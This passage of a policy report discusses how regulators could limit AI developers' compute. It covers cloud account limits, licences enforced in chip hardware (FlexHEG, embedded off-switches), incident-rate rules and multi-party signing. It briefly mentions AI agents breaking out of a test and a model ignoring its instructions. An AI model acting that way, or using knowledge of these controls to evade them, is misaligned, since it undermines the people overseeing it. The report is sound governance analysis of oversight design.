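Some developers run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would give them the same duties as cloud providers, but a developer that has to limit its own compute needs closer checking than one whose provider enforces the limit.

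### Why a regulator should decide

Heim and colleagues also see a role for providers in enforcing their own terms of service. Those terms are a poor basis for cutting a developer's compute after incidents, mainly because the large cloud companies have conflicts of interest. Google, for example, supplies compute to Anthropic and also trains competing models. It could gain by restricting a rival, but it would lose revenue if it cut off a good customer.

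A provider also sees only part of a developer's compute. Suppose a developer rents 60,000 accelerators from one company and 40,000 from another. If only the larger supplier cuts its supply by 25 per cent, the developer loses 15,000 accelerators, or 15 per cent of its total. A regulator could set a combined limit of 75,000 across both suppliers, and it would have the incident reports to base that figure on.

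The best argument for letting providers act alone is speed. A provider that finds an attack coming from its machines should stop it immediately and leave the regulator to decide what happens next. Aviation divides the work similarly. The rules specify when an airline must refuse a passenger, and the airline's staff carry them out.

### How a chip licence works

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could block computations that broke a rule. A rule could, for example, require a current licence for any computation above a certain size.

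The regulator would issue the licence as a digitally signed file. The developer could deliver it by any route, so the chips wouldn't need an internet connection. When the licence expired, the guarantee processor would block large computations until it received a new one. The regulator might renew the licence after an audit, renew it for less computation, or let it lapse. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence of this kind, which never requires the regulator to send a stop command, the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

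The drawback is that a reduction can't take effect until the old licence runs out. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three-month licences, which would let a developer carry on for up to three months after an incident. Weekly licences would shorten the wait but create more work and more chances for a late renewal to stop a data centre needlessly.

When a chip's licence lapses, the chip could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that still allow small groups of chips to work together, or allow particular approved jobs.

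*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into AI chips, each of which would need authorisation. Each block would have a usage allowance, and the chip would stop working properly when the allowances ran out. A licence could then grant a set amount of computation as well as a period of time. Even 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million transistors, about half a per cent of the number on Nvidia's H100 chip.

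### A licence that follows the incident rate

None of these designs ties a developer's licence to its errors, but a regulator could do so when it renews the licence. In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 accelerators, which can supply 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Its agents run for 20 million agent-hours every three months. The regulator cuts the licence by a quarter if the rate over the past three months exceeds 3 incidents per 10 million agent-hours, and restores it once the rate falls to 2 or lower.

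| End of month | Incidents in the past three months | Rate per 10 million agent-hours | Next month's licence, in accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 1.5 | 72 million |
| February | 5 | 2.5 | 72 million |
| March | 7 | 3.5 | 54 million |
| April | 5 | 2.5 | 54 million |
| May | 4 | 2.0 | 72 million |

The same rate of 2.5 leads to a full licence in February and a reduced one in April, because the two thresholds differ. Unlike the collateral formula, this rule does not let the developer buy the compute back.

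Bad luck alone would sometimes trigger a cut in compute, so the regulator should let the developer explain the incidents before the next renewal.

### What exists in December 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, classes cloud limits as already in use. It concludes that off-switches in chips still need research and development, and that disabling chips remotely is politically speculative because countries would object to another state controlling their computers.

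| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider limits or suspends an account | In use |
| Licences enforced by updating existing chips' firmware, their built-in control code | Proposed |
| FlexHEG | Early proof of concept, begun by 2024 |
| Security blocks inside the AI chip | Proposed for future chips |
| Any of these tied to an incident rate | No known example |

The FlexHEG proof of concept used ordinary components costing less than $5,000 per unit, and its designers did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

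The nearest legislation is the US Chip Security Act, which aims to stop companies smuggling advanced chips to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

Reports disagree about what the Chip Security Act would require. In March, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House committee's version did not require manufacturers to include location tracking or remote shut-off. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, said it did require location verification. Neither report mentions a licence to operate a chip, so the Act would probably do little to limit an American developer's compute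 in the United States.

### Chips already sold

Manufacturers cannot add built-in hardware to chips they have already sold. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, they estimate that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the old chips would remain useful for frontier development until between 2030 and 2034.

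A firmware update could add a simple licence to existing chips sooner. The update would probably need the manufacturer's help and would rely on whatever security the chips already have. For the next few years, cloud limits are the more realistic option.

### What a cut leaves running and what it interrupts

A trained model is a set of files, so a developer that loses a quarter of its chips can still run the model on the rest. Fewer people may be able to use it at once, but it will give the same answers, including any that help people build weapons.

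A cut can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. Suppose a developer uses 60 per cent of its compute for customers, 30 per cent for training and 10 per cent for safety research and monitoring. If it spreads a 25 per cent cut evenly, customers lose a quarter of their service, and monitoring shrinks just when the regulator most needs it. If the regulator protects customers and safety work, training loses five-sixths of its compute, dropping from 30 to 5 per cent of the original total.

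Protecting safety work from limits on compute is difficult. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers can probably distinguish large training runs from running a model for customers, but neither a provider nor a guarantee processor can tell why somebody is running a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching software for security flaws, which looks the same whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. Auditors inside the company would have to check which work counts as safety work.

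### How quickly better algorithms offset a cut

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI has published estimates of this gain of about threefold a year and about sixfold a year. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, a developer with 75 per cent of its chips gets back to its original effective compute after t years, where:

0.75 × g^t = 1

t = ln(1 / 0.75) / ln(g)

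With g = 3: t = 0.288 / 1.099 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months

With g = 6: t = 0.288 / 1.792 ≈ 0.16 years, or about two months

| Cut in training compute | Time to recover at threefold a year | Time to recover at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months |
| 83% (the protected cut above) | 20 months | 12 months |

These recovery times are probably too short, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms and the cut would slow them down. Even after recovering, the developer stays two or three months behind where it would have been for as long as the 25 per cent cut lasts, because without the cut it would have had both the better algorithms and all its chips.

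A fixed limit fails if the aim is to stop models becoming more capable. To hold effective compute steady, the regulator would have to cut the licensed amount by about 9 per cent a month if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and by about 14 per cent if they became six times as efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise such limits, and tighten them when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. The panel would need reliable tests, and its revisions would always lag somewhat behind progress.

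### When to cut compute and when to restrict a model

When the fault lies in a particular model or capability, restricting it is usually better than limiting compute. Suppose a developer's agents cause 20 incidents a month, 16 of them involving the same model. Running a quarter fewer agents of every kind would leave about 15 incidents, while withdrawing that model would leave four if its replacement didn't have the same fault.

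| Incident | Most suitable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get dangerous help with one task, such as hacking | Restrict that capability | Other uses of the model can continue |
| One model often ignores its instructions | Withdraw the model | The fault remains however few chips it runs on |
| Agents break out of a test | Stop that kind of test immediately | A licence could take weeks to expire |
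| Incidents rise across several models and the developer can't explain why | Cut compute | The problem is probably in how the company works, and a cut reduces how much it runs |
| Somebody steals a model | Neither | The thief can run it on other chips |

A compute cut suits a developer that has grown faster than its ability to supervise its systems. It works like California's limits on driverless fleets. It is also useful as a penalty when a developer refuses to restrict a model, because a cloud provider can enforce the cut without the developer's cooperation.

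### Who controls the switch

An authority that could switch off any company's chips could use that power to punish a critic or favour a competitor. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They would guard against this mainly by requiring several parties, such as different governments, to sign any change to the rules. If five parties share control and three must sign, no single government can impose a new restriction.

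Licences that expire complicate this, because a party can cause a cut simply by refusing to sign. If a renewal needs k signatures out of n, the number of refusals that will block it is:

n − k + 1

| Signatures needed, out of five | Refusals that block a renewal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures would let any one government shut the developer down, while requiring only one would let a single lenient government keep a dangerous developer running. Requiring three guards equally against both risks, because three governments would have to refuse to sign to shut the developer down, and three would have to sign to keep it running.

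The permanent basic rules would also limit the damage from abuse by the authorities, since small-scale computing could continue whatever they did. Petrie and colleagues compare these rules to a bill of rights. But a mistake in permanent rules could not be corrected, and a model that everyone considered safe when they approved it may turn out to be dangerous.

Shared control does not protect against accidents. If many data centres relied on the same licensing system, one fault could stop them all. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed recovery from a faulty update as a problem for further work.

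Governments could get much of the same power without new chips, by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful ones. The FlexHEG design would be less dangerous if the chips only reported how the developer used them and could not block anything. The regulator would then have to go through a cloud provider or a court to cut the developer's compute. That would be slower, but the developer could object before losing its compute.
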